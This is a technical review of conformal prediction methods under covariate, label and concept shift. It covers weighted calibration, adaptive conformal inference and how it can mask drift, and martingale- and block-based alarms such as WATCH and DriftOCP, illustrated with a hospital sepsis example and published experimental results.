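Weighted conformal prediction loses its exact coverage guarantee when the weights are estimated. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2022) proves that, in general, no method can provide a useful replacement. To guarantee 90 percent coverage with 95 percent confidence, under any covariate shift and with any finite amount of data, prediction sets would have to include almost any given value at least 85 percent of the time. The paper therefore proposes a method whose guarantee is only approximate but becomes accurate as the samples grow.

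An operator can keep a finite-sample guarantee by assuming more about the shift. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) assumes a known upper limit b on the weights. Its method keeps each calibration case with probability w/b, where w is the case's weight, so that the remaining cases are a sample from the deployment distribution. With 50,000 cases and a limit of 10, about 5,000 remain. If the weights are uncertain, the method uses the worst case within a confidence interval for each one, which is the upper end for cases that the set misses and the lower end for cases that it covers. The intervals are valid only if the two input distributions are smooth enough.

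Park and colleagues tested this on images in 345 classes. They calibrated on six image styles together and deployed on one style at a time. The table gives coverage for a 90 percent target, with average set size in brackets.

| Deployment images | Unweighted | Weighted conformal | Worst-case weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick doodles | 93% (5.9) | 90% (3.8) | 93% (6.1) |
| Photographs | 92% (8.7) | 91% (7.2) | 93% (11.8) |
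| Sketches | 86% (13.1) | 88% (18.6) | 92% (40.3) |
| Paintings | 84% (15.4) | 89% (30.0) | 92% (52.8) |
| Infographics | 64% (36.4) | 89% (165.1) | 92% (216.4) |

With estimated weights, weighted conformal prediction recovered most of the lost coverage but stayed one or two points below the target on the three hardest styles. The worst-case method reached the target on every style, but its sets were much larger, partly because its confidence requirement allowed a failure in only one of 100,000 calibration sets.

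The change in set size from the first column to the second was small or negative for doodles and photographs, where the old threshold already covered enough, and largest for infographics, where the model's top answer was wrong 71 percent of the time. A large weight shows only that an input has become more common, whereas larger sets after weighting show that inputs with high scores have become more common. Under pure covariate shift, this is a sign of harm that requires no new labels.

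### Avoiding the full ratio

A ratio between two distributions of images is hard to estimate. Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, avoid estimating it. They learn a threshold h(x) that varies with the input, using quantile regression, which fits a curve that a chosen share of the scores should lie below. They add a penalty that pulls a multiple of this curve, βh, towards the unknown ratio r. The squared distance between the two is

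$$E_{\text{old}}\big[(\beta h - r)^2\big] = E_{\text{old}}\big[\beta^2 h^2\big] - 2\,E_{\text{new}}\big[\beta h\big] + \text{constant},$$

because weighting old inputs by r gives the same average as taking new inputs directly. The right-hand side needs only one average over old inputs and one over new inputs. The constant doesn't affect which curve is best.

The penalty helps because, if the method can represent the likelihood ratio as a curve, no small step from the best curve in the ratio's direction improves the fit. This condition implies 90 percent coverage on the new data. If the method can't represent the ratio, coverage can fall short by an amount that depends on the distance between the ratio and the nearest curve the method can represent.

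Joshi and colleagues tested the method on microscope images of cells given one of 1,339 genetic treatments, treating each of 14 laboratory experiments in turn as the new data. The method's coverage differed from the 90 percent target by 1.56 points on average, compared with 4.03 for weighted conformal prediction and 5.36 for the unweighted method. Its sets were about as large as those of the other methods. The method produces no explicit weights, so an operator who wants to monitor the effective sample size has to estimate them separately.

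Even when the likelihood ratio is known, the score still has to be chosen. In *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (Li, 2026), the best score is one divided by the density of the label given the input. Li proves that this score, combined with a randomized form of weighted calibration, gives the smallest expected set size in deployment among all methods that keep their coverage for every dataset with the same weights. The result holds for any number of calibration cases. The weights affect only the threshold, so a hospital can keep the same score when its mix of patients changes.

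Li's randomization also makes full sets rarer. In the earlier example, the patient with a weight of 10 would have a 31 percent chance of getting every label, instead of always getting every label. The density is unknown in practice, but a poor estimate makes the sets larger without reducing their coverage. An operator who adopts the randomized rule should expect fewer full sets under the same shift.

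### When class frequencies change

Under label shift, the weight depends on the label instead of the input. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) uses w(y) = q(y)/p(y), the frequency of class y in deployment divided by its frequency at calibration. The new case takes the weight of the candidate label, so each label has its own threshold.

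The hospital can estimate the new frequencies from the model's predictions. Suppose the model predicts sepsis for 80 percent of septic patients and 5 percent of the others. If it now predicts sepsis for 12.5 percent of all patients, the share q of septic patients satisfies 0.80q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.125, so q is 10 percent. If that share was 5 percent at calibration, the weight is 2 for "sepsis" and 0.90/0.95, or 0.95, for "no sepsis". In a test on wine-quality data with changed class frequencies, true weights gave coverage close to the target, and estimated weights gave slightly less coverage.

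The hospital has to decide which kind of shift it faces before it chooses weights. If sepsis becomes twice as common, more records look septic, so a classifier that compares old and new records detects a change. Input weights would correct for the larger number of such records, but they rely on the risk for a given record staying the same, and in an outbreak that risk rises.

### A shift that leaves the weights unchanged

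In the earlier example of a new strain, coverage fell from 90 to 66 percent although no record changed. A classifier can't tell the old records from the new ones, so all weights are close to 1. The effective sample size therefore stays close to its maximum, no set becomes full, and the weighted threshold equals the old one. The weighted estimate of coverage stays at 90 percent.

A concept shift can be more misleading when it comes with a covariate shift, because the weights change. If more children arrive and a new strain affects them more severely, weighting gives more influence to the children in the calibration set, and the prediction sets may grow. But the scores still come from last year's children, so the hospital has corrected for the number of children and not for the strain. Angelopoulos and colleagues also cover weights that an operator fixes in advance, which can favour recent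 cases. These can help with a concept shift, but only once recent cases have labels.

Weighting also removes evidence of the shifts it corrects. If the weights are accurate, measured coverage returns to about 90 percent, so a monitor that tracks only coverage no longer detects the change in patients. A hospital can keep that evidence by recording the weights and continuing to compute the sets the old threshold would have given.

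When some labels arrive, the hospital can compare the measured coverage of the old sets with the weighted estimate, which was 64 percent in the example with groups A and B. Coverage of 63 percent among 200 randomly chosen patients would support the weights. Coverage of 45 percent would be too low for sampling error to explain easily, so either the weights are wrong or the relation between records and sepsis has changed. Prinster and colleagues use a martingale to test the weights continuously in this way.

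## Does adaptive conformal inference hide drift?

Adaptive conformal inference hides drift from anyone who monitors only coverage, because it keeps coverage near its target however the data change. The drift still appears in the method's adapted level and usually in its set sizes, so an operator who records both can notice it. Unlike likelihood-ratio weights, the method also works under concept shift, but it needs the true label after every prediction.

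### One adjustment per label

In ordinary split conformal prediction, the target miss rate α determines which calibration score becomes the threshold. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace α in that rule with a level that changes after each case:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{miss}_t).$$

Here miss is 1 if the set left out the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.01, a hit raises the level by 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001, and a miss lowers it by 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009. One miss therefore cancels nine hits. The table covers five patients.

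| Patient | Level for this patient | Result | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | hit | 0.101 |
| 2 | 0.101 | miss | 0.092 |
| 3 | 0.092 | miss | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.083 | hit | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.084 | hit | 0.085 |

A lower level gives larger sets. With 999 calibration patients, a level of 0.100 puts the threshold at the 900th smallest score, and a level of 0.083 puts it at the 917th.

If the sets miss twelve patients in a row, the level falls from 0.100 to −0.008. A negative level has no finite threshold, so the next set contains every label and can't miss. The level then climbs by 0.001 per patient until it is back at zero. A level above 1 gives an empty set, which always misses, so the level falls again.

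### Why the long-run miss rate reaches its target

These two extremes are all that the proof needs. Each update changes the level by less than γ, and a level outside the range from 0 to 1 always moves back towards it. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates for T patients gives

$$\alpha_{T+1} = \alpha_1 + \gamma\,(\alpha T - \text{misses}),$$

and rearranging this gives

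$$\text{misses} - \alpha T = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma}.$$

The left side is the number of misses above the target. If the level starts at 0.10 and γ is 0.01, the right side is at most (0.10 + 0.01)/0.01 = 11 and at least (0.10 − 1.01)/0.01 = −91. After 10,000 patients, the hospital must have between 909 and 1,011 misses, a miss rate between 9.1 and 10.1 percent. The permitted gap between the miss rate and the target shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

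The proof assumes nothing about the patients or the model, so the bound would hold even if the patients changed every day or an adversary chose them.

Gibbs and Candès tested adaptive conformal inference on daily stock-market volatility, with a step size of 0.005 and a forecasting model refitted to the latest 1,250 trading days. They examined 12 stocks and highlighted four on which a constant level had clearly failed, including Fannie Mae, whose volatility the constant-level intervals failed to cover during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive intervals' coverage over 500-day windows stayed within the range that random misses at a constant rate would produce.

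A second test involved predicting county vote totals in the 2020 US presidential election, with the counties ordered by time zone. Coverage with a constant level dropped sharply when the counts moved to a new time zone, while coverage with an adaptive level stayed close to 90 percent.

### Where the evidence goes

The bound holds for any model and any data, so long-run coverage of 90 percent is not evidence that the model is good or that nothing has changed. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) gives an extreme example, a rule that ignores the data and returns the widest possible interval for 90 percent of cases and the narrowest for the rest. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) prove in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* that a method can reach exactly the target coverage using only empty or unlimited sets.

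Adaptive conformal inference moves the evidence of drift into the level. By the equation above, the level equals its starting value minus γ times the number of excess misses. If a hospital uses γ = 0.01 and its level has fallen from 0.10 to 0.04, its prediction sets have missed the true label for exactly six more patients than the 10 percent target.

The level also estimates how far off the old calibration is. Gibbs and Candès define the ideal level as the one that would give the target miss rate on the current data. Without a shift and with a large calibration set, it is about 0.10. If it falls to 0.05, then to cover 90 percent of the new patients, the hospital needs sets that would have covered 95 percent of the old ones. Gibbs and Candès measure the size of a shift by how much the ideal level changes.

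In the earlier example of a new sepsis strain, coverage with a fixed threshold fell from 90 to 66 percent and no set changed. With adaptive conformal inference, the extra misses would lower the level, and more patients would get both labels until coverage was back at 90 percent. The average set size would rise, so we could detect the concept shift from set size, which we could not do with a fixed threshold. This is possible only because the labels now affect the threshold.

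### The evidence that one shift leaves

Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, calculates how many excess misses a drift can cause before the method has absorbed it. The analysis uses a variant that adjusts the threshold q directly instead of the level:

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(e_t - \alpha),$$

where e is 1 if the new score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. The gain η plays the role of γ.

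Atarmla calls each such exceedance an alarm and is written for monitors that never receive labels. If the score is a sensor's error, for example, an exceedance does not directly measure coverage. If the score is the nonconformity score of the true label, an exceedance means the prediction set missed that label, so the results apply to coverage. The results are exact for the threshold version and approximate for the level version of Gibbs and Candès.

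Suppose every score rises by 1 and stays there, and the gain is 0.05. The threshold has to rise by 1 to restore the old exceedance rate. Each excess exceedance raises it by 0.05, so the rate returns to its target after 1/0.05 = 20 excess exceedances. With gain η, a step of height d causes d/η excess exceedances, to within one. The number doesn't depend on the target rate, the shape of the noise or how long the shift lasts. Atarmla simulated six step heights between 0.5 and 3 with normally distributed noise, and all 50 runs at each height gave exactly the predicted count.

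In these simulations, the noise had a standard deviation of 1. With a fixed threshold, a step of 1 would permanently raise the miss rate from 10 to 39 percent. With the tracker, about half of the 20 extra misses occur in about the first 55 cases, and about 90 percent within roughly 200 cases. A hospital that sees 20 patients a day and reports coverage every quarter would count about 200 misses among 1,800 patients instead of 180. Its coverage would be 88.9 percent, only 1.6 ordinary standard errors below the target.

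A gradual drift instead raises the tracker's miss rate slightly for as long as it lasts. If the scores rise by 0.0005 with every case, the threshold has to rise at the same speed. With a step size of 0.05, this requires a miss rate 0.0005/0.05 = 0.01 above the target, or 11 percent instead of 10. After 10,000 cases, the scores have moved by five standard deviations, and a fixed threshold would miss almost every case, while the tracker still misses 11 percent.

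For a ramp of slope c, the excess rate is c/η, up to a slope of η(1 − α), which is 0.045 in the example. At that slope or above, the threshold can't keep up and the long-run exceedance rate goes to 100 percent. Both results assume that the drift adds the same amount to every score at a given time and that the remaining noise is independent and identically distributed across cases. Real shifts often change the spread of the scores too, so the counts are order-of-magnitude estimates.

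### Coverage that is too steady

The tracker also changes how much coverage varies by chance. In any window of cases, the number of excess misses equals the change in the threshold over the window divided by η. When nothing drifts, the threshold stays in a narrow band. With a gain of 0.05, its standard deviation in Atarmla's simulations was 0.11. The number of excess misses therefore stays small however long the window is, and the standard deviation of the miss rate shrinks in proportion to 1/L for a window of L cases. For independent misses, it would shrink only in proportion to 1/√L. For long windows, the standard deviation is approximately

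$$\frac{1}{L}\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{\eta\,\varphi}},$$

where φ is the density of the scores at the threshold. The table compares this behaviour with the ordinary binomial formula, for a target miss rate of 10 percent and a gain of 0.05.

| Window | Binomial standard deviation | Measured standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cases | 3.0 points | 2.5 points |
| 400 cases | 1.5 points | 0.79 points |
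| 800 cases | 1.1 points | 0.40 points |
| 3,200 cases | 0.53 points | 0.10 points |

An operator who applies binomial limits to adaptive coverage will therefore miss drifts that could be detected from the data. For example, the quarterly figure of 88.9 percent is about six standard deviations below the target when the standard deviation is calculated for adaptive coverage instead of from the binomial formula.

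Atarmla compared the binomial and corrected limits on windows of 800 cases. The binomial limit was a miss rate of 13.2 percent and the corrected limit was 12.0 percent. Neither raised a false alarm in 40 runs of 60,000 cases. When drift added 1.6 percentage points to the miss rate, the corrected limit detected it in every run and the binomial limit in 12 percent of runs. For the ramp above, which adds one point, a limit of three standard deviations requires a window of about 960 cases with the corrected formula and 8,100 with the binomial one.

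Whether a drift is detected depends more on its speed than on its final size. In another simulation, with binomial limits and windows of 400 cases, a drift that added 1.6 points went undetected in 97 percent of runs when it ended at four standard deviations and in 88 percent when it ended at sixteen.

Coverage this steady also hurts the people who use the sets. A predictor whose sets had exactly a 90 percent chance of containing each true label would average 1,000 misses in 10,000 cases, with a standard deviation of 30. The adaptive method, with γ = 0.01, can't have more than 1,011. It stays within that limit by making sets larger than necessary after a run of bad luck and too small after a run of good luck.

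Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that some such cost is unavoidable for methods that keep the long-run miss rate close to its target on every possible data stream. If the permitted gap between the miss rate and its target shrinks no faster than 1/√T, a method can still do as well on unchanged data as split conformal prediction, up to a constant factor. If the gap has to shrink faster, the method must depart from ideal sets more often. Adaptive conformal inference with a constant step is at the strict end, and its threshold keeps moving on unchanged data. A drift alarm based on the threshold or the level has to allow for that movement.

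### Drifts that look the same

Many operators want a monitor to ignore slow, harmless drift, such as the ageing of a hospital's patients. Atarmla proves that a monitor that does this cannot detect some faults if it uses only the scores.

Suppose the hospital tolerates harmless drift of up to 0.0005 per case in either direction. The scores could rise by 0.0005 per case because of harmless drift alone, or because a fault raises them by 0.001 per case while harmless drift lowers them by 0.0005. A monitor that raises an alarm in at most 5 percent of runs with harmless drift alone therefore also does so in at most 5 percent of runs with the fault. After 10,000 cases, the fault's effect has grown to ten standard deviations of the noise.

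In general, a monitor that has to tolerate drift up to some speed can't reliably detect faults up to twice that speed. This limit also applies to conformal test martingales, and more data doesn't remove it.

Adaptive conformal inference can hide drift when the operator treats everything it absorbs as normal. With a gain of 0.05, an operator who accepts miss rates within one point of the target accepts every drift of up to 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 per case in either direction. Faults of up to 0.001 per case can then go undetected, because a fault that size can move the drift from one end of the accepted range to the other. A larger gain restores coverage sooner after a sudden change but also absorbs faster drifts.

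If the score is the nonconformity score of the true label, any threshold produces the same misses in both worlds. The hospital can't detect the fault, but coverage is no worse than under the harmless drift in the first world. If the score uses no labels, the fault could be ruining the predictions. The limit is a worst case, because harmless drift rarely runs in exactly the opposite direction to a fault. A second score or a sample of labels may distinguish the two worlds.

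### A hundred labels instead of three

Kasa and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive thresholds on a stream of corrupted ImageNet photographs with 1,000 possible labels. In the gradual version, corruption severity rose from the lowest of five grades to the highest and then fell, while the type of corruption varied at random. The adaptive method, FACI, is a variant of adaptive conformal inference and received the true label after every image.

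| Measure | Fixed threshold | FACI |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage | 59% | 90% |
| Average set size | 3.1 | 101 |
| Largest coverage error in any 128 images | 70 points | 7 points |
| Largest average set size in any 128 images | 3.6 | 455 |

With the fixed threshold, drift was visible in coverage but almost invisible in set size. In the worst window, coverage was about 20 percent, while the sets averaged no more than 3.6 labels. With FACI, coverage stayed close to 90 percent, but the sets grew so large that any operator plotting their size would have noticed the change.

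The size of the increase depends on the method as well as the drift. Three other online methods also averaged 90 percent coverage on the same stream, with average sets of 117, 403 and 417 labels. An operator can therefore compare average sizes over time only while the method and its settings stay the same. The average also hides how set sizes are distributed. If 90 percent of the sets held one label and 10 percent held all 1,000, the average would be 100.9, almost the same as FACI's, but most users would receive ordinary-looking sets and the rest would receive useless ones. An operator can detect this by measuring the share of sets that contain every label.

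### Is hidden drift a problem?

A defender of adaptive conformal inference can reply that users were promised coverage. A doctor who relies on 90 percent sets is better off with larger sets that maintain that coverage than with small sets that fall below it and an alarm three weeks later. On this view, stable coverage means that the adjustment has worked, and the operator can still find the drift in the level or the set size.

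The reply is right about the users' immediate interest, as the photographs show, but it leaves out three things. First, the coverage guarantee is an average over time, so it can hold even if the sets repeatedly miss the true label in one group of patients and then include every label in another. Second, larger sets can be useless, since a set with both "sepsis" and "no sepsis" doesn't help the doctor. Third, the model stays as bad as the drift has made it until someone decides to retrain it, and a hospital whose dashboard shows only coverage no longer has a signal to prompt that decision.

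The reply also depends on labels arriving for every patient. Gibbs and Candès leave delayed and batched labels as an open problem. In the earlier example of selective labels, doctors mostly tested patients about whom the model was unsure, and coverage among the tested patients was 93 percent when true coverage was 82 percent. An adaptive rule that used only those labels would count too few misses, raise the miscoverage level and shrink the sets, which would lower true coverage further.

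### Setting an alarm on the level

To set an alarm, the operator needs to know how far the level moves when the distribution has not changed. A prediction set misses the true label when that label's p-value is at or below the current level. As with the martingales, these p-values are independent and uniform under exchangeability if every new case joins the calibration set. The operator can therefore simulate the level by applying the update to uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. After simulating a few thousand years, the operator can set the alarm at a limit that the level crosses in, say, 5 percent of them.

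With α = 0.10 and a step size of γ = 0.01, the level has a standard deviation of about 0.021 and is below 0.05 less than 1 percent of the time. The standard deviation grows with the square root of γ, so the operator has to recompute the limit after changing γ. If the calibration set is fixed, the level settles at a value that corrects for an unlucky draw of that set, so the average level in the first few hundred cases is a better baseline than 0.10.

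Suppose a shift doubles the miss rate of the old 90 percent sets to 20 percent, and the ideal level falls to 0.05. Adaptive conformal inference reaches that level after about five excess misses, and measured coverage hardly changes. The level sometimes reaches 0.05 by chance, so a single reading is weak evidence of a shift. An average level of 0.05 over 1,000 patients is strong evidence, because the average has a standard error of about 0.01 when there is no shift.

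An operator who has all the labels can detect drift more clearly, with almost no extra work, by also recording whether the old, fixed threshold would have missed each case. In this example, that threshold would miss 20 percent of the same 1,000 patients instead of 10 percent. That difference is more than ten standard errors, compared with about five for the average level. The level is still useful to an operator who has not kept the old threshold or who wants to know how much larger the sets need to be.

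A falling level has an advantage over an alarm that responds to any change in the data, because the level falls only when misses exceed the target. A benign shift that makes predictions easier raises it. However, like average coverage, the level can hide a loss of coverage in one group.

There is little evidence that such alarms work in practice. Atarmla's detection tests support the idea, because the excess miss rate in a window gives the same information as the change in the threshold, but the tests used simulated noise. In time-series forecasting, interval width plays the same role as set size and raises its own problems.

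A related test shows why an internal quantity should be checked before it is trusted. *PromptShift-CRC* (2026) describes an online method for language models that measures how much each prompt differs from a pool of earlier ones. This drift statistic is not the adapted level, but an operator might expect it to predict failures. On questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, steps in the top tenth of drift values had a violation rate 2.4 points higher than the rest. On prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, the top tenth had a rate 4.4 points lower than the rest with one model and 2.7 points lower with another. In all three groups of real prompts, larger jumps in the statistic at a shift were associated with fewer violations afterwards. The paper concludes that the statistic measures how unusual a prompt is and should not be used as an alarm.

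### Holding the threshold still between alarms

Another way to keep the evidence of drift is to adapt only after detecting a change. Liang and colleagues propose such a method, DriftOCP, which also needs a label after every case. It keeps the threshold constant for a round of cases and monitors the misses, so coverage within a round is evidence about the data.

After each case, the method checks every block of cases in the round that ends with the latest one, from that case alone to the whole round. For each block, it divides the excess or shortfall of misses by the square root of the block's length, and it declares drift if any result exceeds a limit. It checks every block because errors can cancel. If coverage is too high for 500 cases and too low by the same amount for the next 500, the total over all 1,000 looks normal, but the last 500 have too many misses. After an alarm, the method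 starts again with short rounds. If there is no alarm, the next round is up to three times as long, and the method sets its threshold from the scores in the round just finished.

Liang and colleagues measure performance by adding up the gaps between the target coverage and each case's true coverage probability. They prove that DriftOCP's total gap is as small as any method of this kind can guarantee, up to logarithmic factors, under both sudden changes and gradual drift. For this proof, they assume that the cases are independent and that the scores come from a model trained on separate data.

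The limit in the proof is too high for a practical alarm. For a round that starts at case 1,000, it is about 69, so a block would need about 5,900 cases to exceed it even if every prediction set missed. An operator would have to find a lower limit by simulation. The scheduled updates can also adjust to a slow drift without triggering an alarm, so the operator should record the threshold at the start of each round and compare it with earlier ones.

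## Can one system adapt to harmless shift and still raise alarms?

A system can do both if the operator decides in advance which changes to tolerate and keeps at least one measurement that does not adapt.

The mix of patients in a hospital changes with the seasons, and staff would soon ignore a monitor that raised an alarm at every change. A standard conformal test martingale has this problem because it reacts to any departure from exchangeability. Adaptive conformal inference has the opposite problem, because its coverage hardly changes during a shift and so gives little sign of it. In one experiment in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, a shift raised the miss rate to 48.6 percent with a fixed threshold, but an adaptive threshold kept it at 10.7 percent.

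Statistics can't determine which changes are tolerable. A hospital might accept any change in its patients as long as the relation between records and sepsis stays the same, or any change that keeps the miss rate below 12 percent. If children are 2 percent of patients and a new strain lowers their coverage from 90 to 40 percent, the overall miss rate rises from 10 to 11 percent, so only the first rule requires an alarm. Any tolerance for drift can also hide faults. Atarmla proved that a monitor that uses only the scores and tolerates drift up to some speed can miss faults of up to twice that speed.

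### Testing whether the weights still work

Prinster and colleagues' WATCH method tolerates changes in the inputs that likelihood-ratio weights can correct. It jointly tests the assumptions that the relation between inputs and labels has not changed and that the estimated weights are right. If either assumption is false, the evidence for an alarm can grow.

The test ranks each new score among the calibration scores, but each calibration case counts in proportion to its weight. The weighted p-value is the share of the total weight that belongs to cases with higher scores, plus a random fraction of the new case's own share. In the earlier example, ten of the 100 calibration patients were from group B, which had the ten highest scores and then grew from 10 to 40 percent of patients. Suppose five of the ten group B calibration patients have higher scores than a new patient from group B, and the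 random fraction is 0.5. The ordinary p-value is 5.5/101, or 0.05. With weights of 4 for group B and 0.67 for group A, the weighted p-value is

$$\frac{5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 4}{60 + 40 + 4} = 0.21.$$

The patient looks unusual compared with last year's patients but typical of this year's. Over many patients, about 40 percent of the unweighted p-values would be 0.10 or less, so a standard martingale would soon raise an alarm. With correct weights, only about 10 percent of the p-values would be that low, and the martingale's wealth would not grow.

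WATCH bets on the weighted p-values the way a standard martingale bets on ordinary ones. If the joint claim holds and the p-values are independent, raising an alarm when the wealth reaches 100 limits the lifetime false alarm probability to 1 percent, by Ville's inequality. If a new strain also raises the scores, the weighted p-values cluster near zero and the wealth grows.

A set that contains every label always includes the correct one, so an extreme shift could go unnoticed if most new patients got such sets. WATCH therefore leaves the new patient's own weight out of the p-value when the set contains every label. The patient in the earlier example who held 14.5 percent of the total weight would get a p-value up to 0.145 lower than usual. Many such patients would push the p-values towards zero and cause an alarm.

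### Reading two alarms together

WATCH starts without weights. A second martingale monitors only the inputs, using each new input's distance to its nearest neighbours, so it needs no labels. When this martingale's wealth passes a chosen threshold, WATCH freezes the calibration set and starts using a classifier to estimate weights for both the p-values and the prediction sets, updating the classifier with each new case.

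The two martingales together suggest what has changed:

| Input martingale | Weighted martingale | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Quiet | No detectable change | None |
| Alarm | Quiet | Covariate shift that the weights correct | Keep the model and use the weighted sets |
| Alarm | Alarm | Covariate shift too severe for the weights | Collect labels for the new kinds of input, then retrain |
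| Quiet | Alarm | Concept shift | Retrain on recent labels |

A double alarm is the hardest to interpret. A new strain that arrives together with more children would cause one, but so would a poor weight estimator. In one simulation by Prinster and colleagues, no straight line could separate the old inputs from the new ones. Logistic regression can draw only straight lines, so it gave bad weights, and WATCH raised an alarm even though coverage had risen well above its target. With a neural network instead, coverage stayed on target and WATCH raised no alarm. After a double alarm, a hospital could label some new patients whose records resemble old ones. If the model does worse on them than it did on similar earlier patients, the relation between records and sepsis has probably changed.

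The diagnosis of concept shift is also uncertain, because it relies on the input martingale not raising an alarm. A covariate shift in a feature that hardly affects the distance between records could worsen the model's predictions without triggering it, and would then look like a concept shift.

### An assumption added later

The first four versions of the WATCH paper stated that weighted p-values are independent whenever the weights are exactly right. The fifth version corrects this by adding an assumption called bag sufficiency, which requires that once we know which cases have arrived so far, their order gives no further information about the next case. An infection that spreads from patient to patient could violate this assumption, because the latest cases would be more informative about the next patient than the earlier ones.

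Prinster and colleagues prove that the assumption is necessary with an example of three numbers, each 0 or 1. The first two are fair coin flips. If they are equal, the third is a fair coin flip too. Otherwise, the third equals the second. Each weighted p-value is uniform on its own, but when the second p-value is below 1/2, the third is below 1/3 with probability 11/24 instead of 1/3. A bettor who bets on a small third p-value only in that situation gains 8.3 percent on average, even though the weights are exact. Because the bets are no longer fair, Ville's inequality no longer limits false alarms.

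Under the covariate shifts that WATCH tests for, cases are independent and bag sufficiency always holds, so the correction does not affect the experiments. The frozen calibration set also weakens the false alarm guarantee because, as in the outlier tests, p-values that share a calibration set are not independent. The guarantee holds only if the set is large enough to represent the old scores accurately. A small set that is unrepresentative by chance could cause an alarm without any shift.

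If new cases joined the calibration set instead, they would gradually make later cases look normal, as the red wines did. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes a design that avoids both problems by comparing every new score with a fixed reference set and adding a penalty to allow for that set's sampling error.

### How WATCH performed

Prinster and colleagues tested a benign shift on data from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a US survey of health care use and costs. They trained a neural network on a third of the data and calibrated it on another third. The deployment stream had 3,000 people, and after the 500th it shifted towards younger and better-educated people. Averaged over 200 runs, coverage of the unweighted intervals rose above the 90 percent target, and a standard martingale raised an alarm. WATCH narrowed the intervals, kept coverage at the target and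 raised no alarm.

To test detection of concept shift, they changed the labels based on selected inputs in three datasets. They compared WATCH with the risk tracking of Podkopaev and Ramdas, with its tolerance set to zero. The table gives the average number of labelled cases between the change and the alarm.

| Data | WATCH, lifetime guarantee | Risk tracking, lifetime guarantee | WATCH, run-length guarantee | Risk tracking, run-length guarantee |
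|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

With a lifetime false alarm probability of 1 percent, WATCH was three to five times as fast as risk tracking. With an average run length of 20,000 cases, it was clearly faster only on the superconductor data. WATCH uses the whole score, while risk tracking uses only whether the set missed. WATCH is therefore faster partly because it reacts to changes that have not yet caused misses, and some of these may never cause any. A standard martingale was as fast as WATCH's weighted one, so weighting did not slow detection.

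The delays are measured in labelled cases. If a hospital sees 20 patients a day and waits two weeks for diagnoses, a delay of 116 cases would mean an alarm about 20 days after the change, and 537 cases about 41 days. The input martingale could raise its alarm within days, but the hospital would not know whether the weights had corrected the shift until the diagnoses arrived.

A test on images varied the severity of the shift by brightening photographs from CIFAR-10:

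- With unaltered photographs, neither WATCH nor a standard martingale raised an alarm.
- With the mildest brightening and more than half of the photographs unaltered, the standard martingale soon raised an alarm and WATCH did not.
- With medium brightening and 40 percent unaltered, the wealth of WATCH grew but did not reach the alarm threshold.
- With the strongest brightening and 30 percent unaltered, WATCH raised an alarm.

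In a larger test with many kinds of corruption, WATCH raised about a third as many unnecessary alarms as the standard martingale. On the strongest corruptions, its average delay was 130 cases, compared with 170 for the standard martingale. Prinster and colleagues counted only the mildest corruption as benign in this test, and by that standard the missing alarm at medium brightening was a failure. But corruption strength is a poor measure of harm, which depends on whether the weighted sets still reach their coverage target.

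WATCH has a strict formal definition of severity. A shift is benign if the weighted p-values stay uniform, which implies correct coverage at every target level. Coverage of 97 percent for 90 percent sets therefore counts as harmful, because the sets are larger than necessary. A shift can also start out harmful and become benign once the classifier has seen enough new inputs to estimate the weights. The definition has no setting for an acceptable miss rate, so a hospital that would accept 12 percent may get alarms it does not want. It could run a risk tracker with that tolerance alongside WATCH and treat the tracker's alarms as more urgent.

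*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) tested a re-implementation of WATCH on simulated streams of 20,000 cases that changed halfway. The re-implementation detected an abrupt change of classification rule within 34 to 51 cases. With a threshold chosen to avoid false alarms, it missed three of five subtler changes in a class boundary and took 821 and 5,506 cases to detect the other two. On two of five streams without a change, it raised an alarm at every threshold up to 10,000, which Oda attributes to unstable weights. Because Oda also designed a competing method and did not run the original WATCH code, these failures are better evidence about the difficulty of estimating weights than about WATCH itself.

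The competing method trains two classifiers to distinguish old cases from recent ones. One uses only the inputs, and the other also uses the labels. If the second classifier does better, the relation between inputs and labels has changed. This method made no errors in 40 runs but took 500 to 1,650 cases to respond. It returns "incomparable" when old and new inputs barely overlap, since no data could then show whether the relation has changed.

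### Recalibrating only when coverage drifts

DriftOCP, developed by Liang and colleagues, keeps its threshold constant within each round of cases and tolerates any change that leaves coverage close to its target. When it detects drift, it recalibrates regardless of why coverage changed, so it also works for concept shift.

In their simulations, Liang and colleagues set DriftOCP to detect a shift when a block's excess misses, divided by the square root of the block's length, exceed 4. A block reaches this limit after 20 cases if every set misses, after about 180 if 40 percent miss, and after about 1,600 if 20 percent miss. In a round of 729 cases, a typical block exceeds the limit only if the miss rate reaches about 25 percent. At lower rates, the round usually ends without a detection, and the next scheduled update adjusts the threshold to the new scores. DriftOCP therefore detects large,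 sudden losses of coverage and adapts to moderate ones.

This limit of 4 suits recalibration but is too high for an alarm, because it is more than 13 standard errors when coverage is on target. An operator can leave DriftOCP unchanged and apply a lower limit to the same misses. With a limit of 1.5, or five standard errors, a miss rate of 20 percent would cause an alarm after about 225 cases. The operator should ignore very short blocks, where a few misses in a row can exceed this limit by chance.

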